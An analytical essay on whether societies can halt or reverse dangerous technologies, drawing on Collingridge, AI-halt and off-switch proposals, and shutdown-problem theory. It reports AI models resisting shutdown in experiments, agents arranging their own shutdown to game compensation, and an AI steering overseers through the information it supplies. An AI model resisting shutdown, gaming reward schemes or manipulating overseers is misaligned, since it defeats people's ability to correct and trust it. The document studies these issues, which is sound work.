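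Croy also rejects the advice to keep options open, at least in its simple form. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. A town that builds a railway gives up other uses of the land but gains a way to commute. The number of good options left is what matters, and people have to make predictions to know which ones are good.

Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, while guarding against them may cause serious delay. Croy's example is the search for a cure for AIDS, where it could be reasonable to proceed less flexibly. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone. This is true in the sense that a car with good brakes is easier to control on any road. But Croy's objection stands, because whether better brakes are worth their price depends on the road.

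Croy proposes that people who are completely ignorant have no reason to prefer any path, so they might as well choose at random. When they know a little, they should try several approaches and make sure some are easy to reverse. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the best. Most technologies are also less new than the car was in 1908. Croy notes that the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast, because people had already lived with cars for decades.

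Genus and Stirling think that Collingridge's admirers quote his dilemma but neglect what he wrote about institutions. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners expect demand for electricity to rise and build large power stations just in case. Because electricity is then plentiful, consumers use more of it, which makes the forecast look right. Competition can also narrow a society's choices when every firm tries to be best at the same thing and nobody explores an alternative. A few experts may also dominate a field. In the 1930s, the leading authority on lead in the environment set a limit for safe exposure that was wrong.

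Someone has to be able to overrule the people who made the original decision. Tran calls this "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of a mistake reaches a body with the power to act on it. He adds that a workable alternative must still exist when the evidence arrives. A regulator who learns that a system is dangerous but has nothing to replace it with can do little more than one who never found out.

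Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over those with more power. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and the need for large, quick changes to address problems such as climate change.

### When nobody survives the mistake

Collingridge's remedy depends on somebody surviving the error, so it offers little protection against a technology that might kill everyone at once. Parson has a similar reservation about the environmental successes, arguing that regulators succeeded despite acting late only because nature withstood the damage and did not suddenly collapse.

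Croy's objection is weaker here than for power stations, because the possible loss is so large that a rough estimate of its probability is enough. Suppose that keeping the ability to halt a technology means giving up a thousandth of what ruin would destroy, and that halting is certain to work. The ability is then worth keeping if the chance of needing it is above one in a thousand. Croy accepts that slow, reversible development makes sense once people can reliably predict the danger from failure. But anyone can make a loss sound large enough to justify almost any sacrifice, so there must be some real evidence that the chance is above the threshold.

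Past survival provides little of that evidence either way. Parson discusses fears that genetically altered microbes or particle colliders might cause a worldwide catastrophe. Scientists examined the risks and went ahead, and nothing terrible happened, which Parson allows could have been due to good risk management or luck. If a gamble has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, people will survive it nine times out of ten and could then say that the critics were wrong.

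Taking small steps may do little to keep decisions about technology reversible. Someone walking onto a frozen lake can turn back after every step until the ice breaks, and the step that breaks it looks like the others. AI developers may be in a similar position if each new system is only slightly more capable than the one before. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so they want development to stop well before that point. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might build another.

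Collingridge's own rule was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Applied strictly, it would forbid superintelligence as long as a single failure could be final. Parson recommends a more flexible approach, in which governments impose controls early, before they know exactly which ones they need, and then tighten or loosen them as they learn. He admits that this would shift power from elected bodies towards technical experts.

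### Whether a society can undo a halt

A halt lets people choose again after learning more, which economists call option value, but only if society can actually end the halt. If it can, halting seems to be the cautious choice, because extinction is irreversible.

The invented scores from the first calculation show how much this matters. They were 0 for ruin, 60 for life without the technology, and 100 for success. A thirty-year halt halved the risk and reduced the future's value by 1 per cent. The last column below gives the highest chance of the halt becoming permanent at which halting is still better than carrying on.

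| Chance of ruin if society carries on | Carry on | Halt for thirty years, then go ahead | Tolerable chance that the halt becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98.5 | None |
| 10% | 90 | 94.1 | 12% |
| 30% | 70 | 84.2 | 59% |
| 70% | 30 | 64.4 | Any |

Whether the halt can end matters a great deal at lower risks, but hardly at all when ruin is likely, because even a permanent halt is then better than carrying on. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify stopping. On these scores, that is true only if the chance of the halt becoming permanent is below about one in eight. Someone who thinks life without superintelligence would be nearly as good, and scores it at 95, need not worry about the halt becoming permanent.

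Bans on useful things sometimes last too long, as some of the strongest supporters of a halt acknowledge. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, criticizes American regulators for delaying life-saving drugs, making housing expensive and more or less destroying the country's nuclear power industry. The supplement uses these cases to show that governments can stop a technology, but they also suggest that governments may find it hard to start one again.

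A ban can become entrenched in the same way as a technology. Inspectors and officials would depend on it for their jobs, and firms with exemptions would depend on it for profits. Politicians might also expect more blame for an accident after lifting the ban than for cures that went undiscovered because they kept it.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt. Researchers would need years of success at solving alignment problems and an established consensus that their methods worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry out the work. These conditions are sensible, but none is quantified, and a cautious official could always say that the consensus was not yet strong enough. If the halt expired unless governments renewed it, its supporters would have to keep making their case. But it might then lapse during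 an ordinary political quarrel, even though the danger had not decreased.

Skills decay as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they want to prohibit. Many of them would retire during a thirty-year halt, and their successors would have to relearn from written records what the retirees knew from practice. Allowing smaller, supervised projects would preserve some of this knowledge, but it would also leave more people able to break the ban.

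The same conflict arises over equipment. If governments dismantled the factories that make AI chips, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to replace them, which would give others time to intervene. But everyone else would need about as long to restart after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and factories, which makes their version easier to reverse but also easier to cheat on.

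Rivals may force a halt to end sooner than planned. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

Better methods also weaken any limit on computing power over time. The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. In a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team suggested that the rate for matching existing systems may be far higher. At sixty times a year,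 this would take about 13 months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### Building an Off Switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), want a long worldwide halt but recognise that most governments do not, so they ask governments to keep the option open. Their "Off Switch" is the equipment, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

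The switch would have several settings. In an emergency, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, the authorities would shut down that system. They might then pause development for months or years while they worked out how to enforce a longer pause. A final stage could last for decades, during which safe uses of AI would continue and more kinds of work would be permitted as researchers learned more.

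All of this depends on knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the tools for monitoring this by how close they were to being ready for use. The table gives some of the ratings.

| State of the technology | Examples |
|---|---|
| No technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers, limiting the open release of powerful models |
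| Needs significant work | Moving chips into a few registered data centres, protecting trained models from theft, monitoring research |
| No working prototype | Chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their use, software that monitors what chips are doing, controls on home computers |

Most of the plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examined relied on at least some tools from the bottom row. They conclude that governments must develop these tools before they need them, and that tracking will get harder as chips spread. If leaders waited for a disaster, they might have to switch off nearly everything, because they could not tell dangerous uses from harmless ones.

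Governments have begun to discuss emergency powers, but they are a long way from an Off Switch. In July 2026, two US congressmen introduced a bill that would let the US government shut down rogue AI models (Scroxton, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). British peers asked for a similar power that September (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). Their government refused within days. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good objection to a national switch, and an argument for the international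 one that Barnett and Scher propose.

Officials would need a practical way to stop an AI system as well as the legal authority to do so. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American officials could stop an escaped system by cutting off its electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and backup generators could keep it going. In two recent incidents, data centres kept working after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out that decision. An AI system might also resist shutdown, a problem that has its own body of theoretical work.

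The drawbacks depend on how far governments go. Keeping track of AI chips would be fairly cheap, though inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that a full halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and losing America's technological lead. Their agreement would also ban, outside monitored sites, any collection of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports emergency shutdown systems as a cheap extra precaution, but says they would not be enough alone, because disaster may come without warning.

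### Who could press it, and who could abuse it

A standing power to stop AI would be useful to anyone who wanted to control other people. A government could use it to close down a company that had offended it, or threaten to cut off a country whose hospitals and banks relied on AI. Officials who tracked researchers to find secret laboratories could also use the records against political opponents. Barnett and Scher also worry about hackers, and about a misaligned AI system using an off switch against other AI systems.

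They think that joint control by many countries, with the same rules for all, would reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that carrying on poses a much greater threat of tyranny because a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Barnett and Scher, however, rate the risk of a permanent bad regime as medium both for a halt and for continuing with light regulation. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon has even less reason to accept new surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that may never arrive.

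Sharing control also makes a switch harder to use. Suppose five governments hold it, and each would recognise a real emergency nine times in ten and has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any year. If all five must agree, they will respond to only 59 per cent of real emergencies. If any one can act alone, there will be a needless shutdown about once a decade. If any three must agree, they will respond to 99 per cent of real emergencies, with almost no needless shutdowns.

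This result assumes that the governments make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty safety test, they may all miss the danger, whatever voting rule they use. They may also share an interest in missing it, since each would lose money and military strength by pressing the switch.

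## What machine shutdown theory says about a society accepting correction

A technology's off switch is useless if the people who run the technology can disable it. Governments can build the equipment for a halt and pass the necessary laws, but someone still has to obey the order. AI researchers have studied this problem in machines for more than a decade. Their results depend more on goals, incentives and information than on electronics, so many also apply to companies, governments and whole societies.

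### Why almost any goal is a reason to resist

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off before it reaches the kitchen, no coffee arrives, so staying on serves its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This holds even if the robot doesn't fear death or value its own existence. An agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it is still running, whether the goal is winning at chess or curing malaria.

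The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If programmers switch a machine's goal from making paperclips to making staples, there will be fewer paperclips, so a machine that cares only about paperclips has a reason to prevent the change. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors, points out that this holds even if the machine knows that its programmers wanted staples all along, because it can understand their wishes without sharing them.

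Organisations, like machines, can have a reason to resist being shut down. A ministry that exists to build dams will build fewer of them if parliament abolishes it, so even honest officials who believe in dams have a reason to prevent its abolition.

Institutions may also have stronger reasons to comply. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what other people want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. Some researchers have tried to show that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that this reveals little about how any particular agent will behave. Similarly, actual ministries usually obey courts, even if most conceivable ministries might defy them.

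Experiments on AI models have given mixed results. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, two of the three almost always did, but the third still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling that model to put shutdown above every other instruction cut its resistance to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the models were told how or why to shut down.

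These tests are weak evidence about catastrophes, because carrying on would not have caused serious harm in any of them. But they suggest that some resistance comes from unclear orders. A government drafting a halt can easily guard against this by stating exactly what must stop and why.

### What a correctable agent has to do

*Corrigibility* sets four requirements for a correctable machine, and each has a counterpart in a society.

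| Requirement | For a machine | For a society |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the stop order | Shut down or accept changes when the programmers ask | Laboratories and factories stop by the date in the order |
| Do not block or manipulate those who give it | Never deceive the programmers or keep them from the button | Officials and firms never hide test results from the regulator or threaten its budget |
| Keep the means of stopping in repair | Mend a broken shutdown button, or at least report it | Governments pay inspectors, rehearse shutdowns and maintain substitutes |
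| Bind successors | Build only machines that also obey | Stop orders also reach later governments, subsidiaries and work that firms move abroad |

An order to shut down has to specify what counts as stopping. If a machine is halfway through constructing a building, letting go of the crane at once could kill someone, but taking the building down first could keep parts of the machine running for days. A society that stopped using a technology its hospitals relied on would face the same choice between stopping quickly and stopping safely.

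The rule against manipulation is harder for a society to apply, because persuading people is a normal part of politics. A firm helps a regulator by giving it accurate evidence of safety, but not if it publishes only its favourable tests. Forbidding particular tricks doesn't remove the reason for using them. Soares and colleagues compare such bans to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. If a law bans gifts to regulators, a firm that still wants their approval may offer them jobs instead.

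The formal version of the requirements adds that the agent must not try to get itself shut down and must otherwise do its job well. Without the second condition, a machine that never did anything would meet the requirements. A society could likewise obey every order to stop by giving up every technology that anyone might want to stop.

An obedient agent also needs a competent overseer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that people can expect to be no worse off for using an agent if three conditions hold: the agent obeys stop orders, the overseer gives one whenever stopping would be better, and people can always shut the agent down without ending up worse off than some agreed baseline.

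The last condition is needed because an agent that always obeys can still avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable, since a sensible overseer will then never give the order. If every hospital in a country came to depend on one company's AI, the company could promise to obey any shutdown order and be fairly sure that none would come. The lock-in that makes technologies hard to change can therefore prevent correction even if no one disobeys.

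### Paying an agent to accept a halt

If an agent resists shutdown because it would lose by stopping, one could try to make up the loss, but the amount has to be right. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for continuing and 4 for shutting down, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. It averages 7 points. If it can give up one point to tell a lie that cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, its average rises to 8.4, so it has a reason to lie. If it receives 16 points for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. At exactly 10 points, it gains nothing by influencing the decision.

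This approach is called utility indifference. Because the value of carrying on changes as the agent acts and learns, the designers add a payment that adjusts with it:

payment = (expected value if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody does)

A government could use the same idea by paying firms what they would have earned without a halt, as governments sometimes pay fishermen to stay in harbour. The firms would then have less reason to fight a halt. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in the machine version, and a careless compensation scheme could share them.

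The compensation covers every loss from shutdown, including any penalty for shutting down badly. In one example, a machine writes the software that controls heavy equipment on a building site. It would not spend even a moment making the equipment respond to a stop order, because the compensation would rise to cancel the penalty. Similarly, a firm whose compensation also covered its fines would have no financial reason to install an emergency valve.

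The compensation also rewards an agent for arranging to be stopped after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The formula gives the agent this amount after tails as well, so it scores 10 either way. If a drug company's compensation for being closed equalled its average profit in cases where it stayed open, it could do the same by getting itself closed whenever a drug trial failed.

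Governments could avoid this by having an independent body set the payment in advance. Carey and Everitt describe a similar solution for machines, which also gives the machines a reason to prepare for a stop order and build obedient successors. But it gives them no reason to keep their overseer properly informed. Likewise, a firm with a guaranteed payment might see no need to lie to the regulator but might not bother to share information either.

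### Patience, indifference and ranked rules

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, for a broad class of agents, the balance between staying on and shutting down must be exact. An agent that even slightly prefers the expected results of staying on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers the results of shutting down will try to get it pressed. He also proved that patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later. This is awkward for anyone who wants a society to be both far-sighted and easy to stop, because a society with plans for the next thousand years has a great deal to lose from a mistaken stop order.

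Thorstad replies that the first theorem assumes the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Someone who dislikes defying a legitimate order doesn't fit this assumption. Many officials carry out court rulings they consider foolish, partly because they think officials should obey courts.

Thornley's own remedy is to build agents with no preference about how long they run. Such an agent does its job while it is running but doesn't try to keep itself running. In later experiments, Cullen and colleagues trained agents like this to collect coins on a small grid. The agents collected nearly as many as possible in whatever time they had, and showed almost no preference about how long that was. Thorstad objects that extra time is often worth having, and that there is no limit to how many coins such agents will forgo. A society that had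 no preference about how long anything lasted would make no effort to keep a good vaccination programme going.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proved that no single reward can meet all five formal requirements in every situation where an agent can tamper with its reward and the reward counts some disasters as successes. He then showed that five separate values can meet the requirements if the agent ranks the values strictly in this order: deferring to its overseer, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and pursuing its task.

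Constitutions often rank rules in a similar way. For example, a government may not cancel an election to put the money to better use. A society could rank obedience to certain stop orders above economic growth, so that officials didn't weigh the two again whenever an order proved expensive. The drawback is delay, because Nayebi's agent asks permission whenever it can, and its overseer has to answer.

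Nayebi also proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, but checking its behaviour over a limited period is feasible. For machines, this favours licences that expire and require a new inspection for renewal. No such theorem covers parliaments, but the same precaution seems sensible for the bodies that succeed them.

### Deferring to someone who may know better

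A stop order can be an obstacle to whoever receives it, but it can also be useful information. If a passenger shouts "stop", a driver should brake even if she sees nothing in the road, because the passenger may have seen a child. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their off-switch game on this idea.

In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether it goes ahead. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good.

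A society in the robot's place might be considering a project with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Going ahead at once is worth 2 points on average, and stopping is worth nothing. If a perfect corrector decides, the project goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. That is 4 points more than going ahead at once, even though the society was right to think that the project was probably good.

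Real correctors make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what happens when the human sometimes chooses wrongly. If a corrector errs at rate e, it blocks that share of good projects and approves the same share of bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than going ahead as long as e is below 0.4, because the society would be wrong 40 per cent of the time if it went ahead. At other odds, too, it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than it would be, as long as the possible gain and loss are equal.

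| Chance that the project is good | Go ahead | Stop | Defer to a perfect corrector | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | −8 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0% | −10 | 0 | 0 | Never |

A society gains most from deferring to a corrector when it is least sure whether continuing would ruin it. If it is certain of ruin, it should stop without deferring, because a perfect corrector would also tell it to stop and an imperfect one might tell it to carry on.

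A larger possible loss also makes stopping more attractive. If failure in the original example is worth −100 points, going ahead is worth −34, so deferring should be compared with stopping, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6 − 46e, where e is the corrector's error rate, so it is better than stopping only if that rate is below about 13 per cent. When ruin would be very much worse than success would be good, a society should halt unless it has an excellent corrector.

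The type of error also matters. With the original stakes, a timid corrector who never approves a bad project is worth obeying even if they block nearly two-thirds of the good ones. A lax corrector who never blocks a good project is better than none if they catch any bad ones. But if a failure loses 100 points, the lax corrector is worse than a simple halt once they miss more than 15 per cent of bad projects.

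Consulting someone also takes time and money. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if deferring uses any resources, an agent that is sure of the answer will never defer, even to a perfect corrector. In the example, deducting one point for a consultation lowers the tolerable error rate from 40 to 30 per cent.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned a human's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A government that plans from one official forecast, with no range of error, risks behaving like the robots that never deferred, because it sees no reason to ask for a second opinion.

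### When there is nothing left to learn

All these gains depend on the corrector knowing something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

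Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down, arguing that if it doesn't, it may never be sure which colour they like. It asks them, and they say red. The machine has now learned everything it wanted from them and has no further reason to obey.

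The same thing can happen in the society's example. At first, deferring to a corrector who is wrong one time in ten is worth 5 points, and going ahead is worth 2. Suppose the society then studies the evidence until it is 95 per cent sure that the project is good. Going ahead is now worth 9 points, and deferring to the same corrector is worth at most 8.5. The society no longer gains by deferring, even though the corrector is as reliable as before. A society that foresees this has a reason to weaken the corrector before the two disagree.

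Russell disputes that this would happen to a well-designed machine. In his view, a machine would reach a fixed and terrible conclusion only if its designers had ruled out the truth at the start. As long as it remained unsure, it would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answers that a machine could stop asking before it was certain, once it expected further questions not to be worth the trouble, and that its best guess could still be disastrously wrong at that point. Alexander concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a machine could misunderstand what humans want in a way that nothing could correct.

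A society can believe for a while that it has nothing left to learn from those who would correct it. For example, a government might spend two years on a public inquiry into a new reactor and read every submission. If a court later orders it to stop, the government may feel that it has already heard everything the judges could know. But if the inquiry's terms excluded nuclear waste, rereading the submissions would never reveal the mistake.

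Deference therefore lasts only if it rests on something besides information. A builder who knows far more about kitchens than his client still has to stop when she tells him to, because it is her kitchen.

### Who could correct humanity

The comparison with machines fails on the question of who has the right to make corrections. A machine's designers can claim that right because they built the machine for a purpose. Religion aside, nobody has such a claim on humanity, which would have to correct itself.

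The human in the off-switch game also knows her own wishes better than the robot does. People may have this advantage over a machine, but they don't have it over one another in judging whether a new technology will lead to disaster.

As with joint control of an off switch, a corrector is less useful if it shares the society's mistakes. In the example, deferring to a corrector that thinks independently and is wrong one time in ten is worth 5 points. If that corrector instead repeats the society's guess half the time, the value falls to 3.5. If it always repeats the society's guess, the value is 2, the same as having no corrector.

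Humanity has one advantage over a single machine in that one part of it can stop another, as a parliament can stop a ministry. The practical question is which part should make the final decision.

Voters have a strong claim because they would live with the results, and they know what they value better than any expert does. But they are much less able to estimate the chance of ruin, and most of their evidence comes from the governments and companies they are meant to correct. Elections come only every four or five years, so a dangerous technology could be in use for most of that time before voters had a say. A national electorate also excludes the foreigners who would share the danger.

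Courts can act between elections, and judges with secure jobs can rule against a government without fear of dismissal. But courts mostly apply laws that others have written. They usually have to wait for someone to bring a case, and they depend on officials to carry out their orders. They are better suited to deciding whether a project has crossed an agreed limit than to choosing the limit.

If two countries agree to halt a technology together, neither country's courts can safely have the final say, because either might release its own country from the agreement. A comment on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, discusses the same problem for an AI that enforces a treaty and suggests making the AI answer to a separate judiciary. The judiciary could be slower and more expensive than the AI because it wouldn't do the enforcing. The comment acknowledges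 that someone would still have to decide how to set up that judiciary.

Future generations may have the most at stake, and they will know how the project turned out, but they can't order anyone in the present to stop it. A guardian could speak for them, but she would be a living person guessing what they would want, with her own opinions and interests.

Future generations are also the successors that the fourth requirement is meant to bind. That requirement protects the power to stop, but it doesn't justify making every ban permanent. If today's society made a ban impossible to lift, later people couldn't correct it.

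An outsider is less likely to share a society's blind spots. A neighbouring country has a claim to be heard because it would also suffer from a serious accident, but it might gain by stopping a rival's project even if the project was safe. If the corrector stops everything, the society in the example gets 0 points, whereas it would get 2 by ignoring the corrector. For humanity as a whole, the only outsiders would be machines or other civilisations, and their authority would need its own justification.

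No single candidate has the knowledge, independence, power and right to correct humanity, so it makes sense to divide the work. Voters could choose how much risk to accept, scientists could estimate the risk, and a court could compare the two. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the verdict wrong, the process fails about 27 per cent of the time. In the example, deferring to this process is still worth 3.3 points, which is more than going ahead alone but less than deferring to a single corrector with a 10 per cent error rate. Each extra step therefore needs to add knowledge or independence.

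### Whether to obey every stop order

Corrigibility can be a virtue in any agent, because being wrong often feels like being right. Pilots who run short of oxygen may feel well while their judgement fails, so they learn to put on a mask when an instrument indicates low oxygen, without waiting until they feel ill. Similarly, a society that accepts correction only after it is convinced of its mistake isn't accepting much correction, since it would have changed course anyway.

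Christiano also argues that a partly corrigible agent may become more so. Even with only a rough idea of what its overseers want, it can tell that they would like it to understand them better, so it will help them fix its faults and build better successors. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble doesn't matter, rather than crossing a balance beam.

Similarly, a country with a free press and fair elections has a way to improve even if many of its laws are unjust. Without a means of changing its laws, even a country with excellent ones will keep whatever mistakes they contain. The argument assumes that the people making the corrections want roughly the right things, which is a much larger assumption about a society than about a machine with well-meaning programmers.

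Some correctors should not be obeyed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A tyrant is a more serious case, because a society that obeyed every stop order would close its newspapers when he told it to. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can obey every order and do harm on balance, or resist correction and do good.

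Obedience can also conceal who is in charge. Officials may follow every instruction from their minister while writing all the briefings he bases those instructions on. He seems to control them, but they have largely decided what he will say. An AI system that understood its overseer very well could do this far more effectively.

If a society obeys only legitimate orders but decides case by case which ones qualify, it relies on the same judgement that the corrector was supposed to check. A government that badly wants to continue will usually find something wrong with the order.

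A society can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on what makes an order valid and making those conditions easy to check. An order might be valid only if it came from a named body, covered a named technology and expired after a set time. The society would then comply first and appeal afterwards, as companies often must when a court issues a temporary injunction.

Appeals make wrongful stops much less harmful. In the original example, deferring to a corrector who is wrong one time in five is worth 4 points. If an appeal always rescues the good projects that the corrector blocks, losing one point each time, and never releases a bad one, deferring is worth about 5.1. Real appeals would make mistakes too, but the society could still accept a more cautious corrector.

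Complying first and appealing later makes sense only if stopping is safe. Halting an experimental AI system for thirty days might cost its developer some money, but halting vaccine production for that long in an epidemic could kill thousands of people before the appeal began.

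## Whether a society can trust its own judgement that it should stop

Nobody outside humanity has a clear right to correct it, so humanity would have to decide for itself that it had become too dangerous to carry on. Such a sweeping verdict deserves suspicion, especially if it leads to an irreversible step.

### Whether the verdict is a delusion

People who seriously conclude that humanity should end are much more likely to be deluded or mentally ill than to be right. Someone who reaches this conclusion alone should talk to a doctor before doing anything else.

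The objection depends on how rare it is for a society to be on course for ruin. Suppose one society in 10,000 is and always finds this out, while one in 100 of the others reaches the same conclusion by mistake. Among a million societies, 100 would correctly conclude that they were on course for ruin and about 10,000 would conclude it wrongly, so the conclusion would be correct only about 1 per cent of the time.

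Independent checks quickly make the verdict more reliable. If a second inquiry also had a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm, only about 100 of the mistaken societies would still conclude that they should stop, and that conclusion would be right half the time. A third such inquiry would raise this to 99 per cent. But a thousand researchers who rely on the same faulty model provide little more evidence than one inquiry.

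Sane people also make mistakes in long arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is therefore

P(ruin) = P(ruin if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(ruin if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the risk of ruin is 99.9 per cent if an argument is sound and 5 per cent if it is flawed, and there is one chance in ten that it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 90 per cent. Making the 99.9 per cent estimate more precise would hardly change this figure.

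Reassuring arguments need the same correction. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists assessed whether its collisions could destroy the Earth, and Ord and his colleagues applied the correction to that work. If such an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in two elite journals, so a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate.

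Doubting the arguments therefore pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, where a halt often makes sense and self-extinction does not. The scores used earlier for success (100) and for life without the technology (60) can show the difference. Anyone who recommends self-extinction must think that ruin would be worse than nothing at all, so ruin now scores −100 and self-extinction scores 0. If q is the chance that the verdict is right and f is the chance that a permanent halt fails, the halt scores at least

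60 − 160qf

This falls below 0 only if qf is above 37.5 per cent. If the verdict has a 90 per cent chance of being a delusion, q is 10 per cent, so qf is at most 10 per cent, and self-extinction is the worse choice even if every halt is certain to fail.

A society needs far less confidence to justify a temporary halt. If waiting ten years lowers the value of every outcome by one point and gives investigators time to settle whether the verdict is right, waiting is better than carrying on whenever q is above about 0.6 per cent. Even the verdict that was right only 1 per cent of the time would justify the halt, as long as people could end it afterwards.

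Moral doubt also counts more heavily against self-extinction than against halting a technology, because a society that later changes its mind about ethics can reverse only the halt. Nobody knows which moral theory is true. *When has the world ever been net positive* notes that some forms of utilitarianism might support extinction if suffering dominates life, while theories based on rights would condemn exterminating people regardless of how much suffering it prevented.

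### When the faulty judgement has to do the stopping

If human decision-making is bad enough to destroy everything of value, a society would have to rely on that same decision-making to stop, much as a compulsive gambler has to decide to leave the table. If the society did stop, that would be some evidence that it was less dangerous than it seemed.

In a hypothetical example, half of all societies are careful and half are reckless. Careful societies have a 10 per cent chance of ruin if they carry on, and 90 per cent of them would halt after a warning. Reckless societies have a 90 per cent chance of ruin, and only 10 per cent of them would halt. If every society carried on, the average risk would be 50 per cent. But the societies that halt would have faced a risk of only 18 per cent, because most of them are careful, while those that ignore the warning face 82 per cent.

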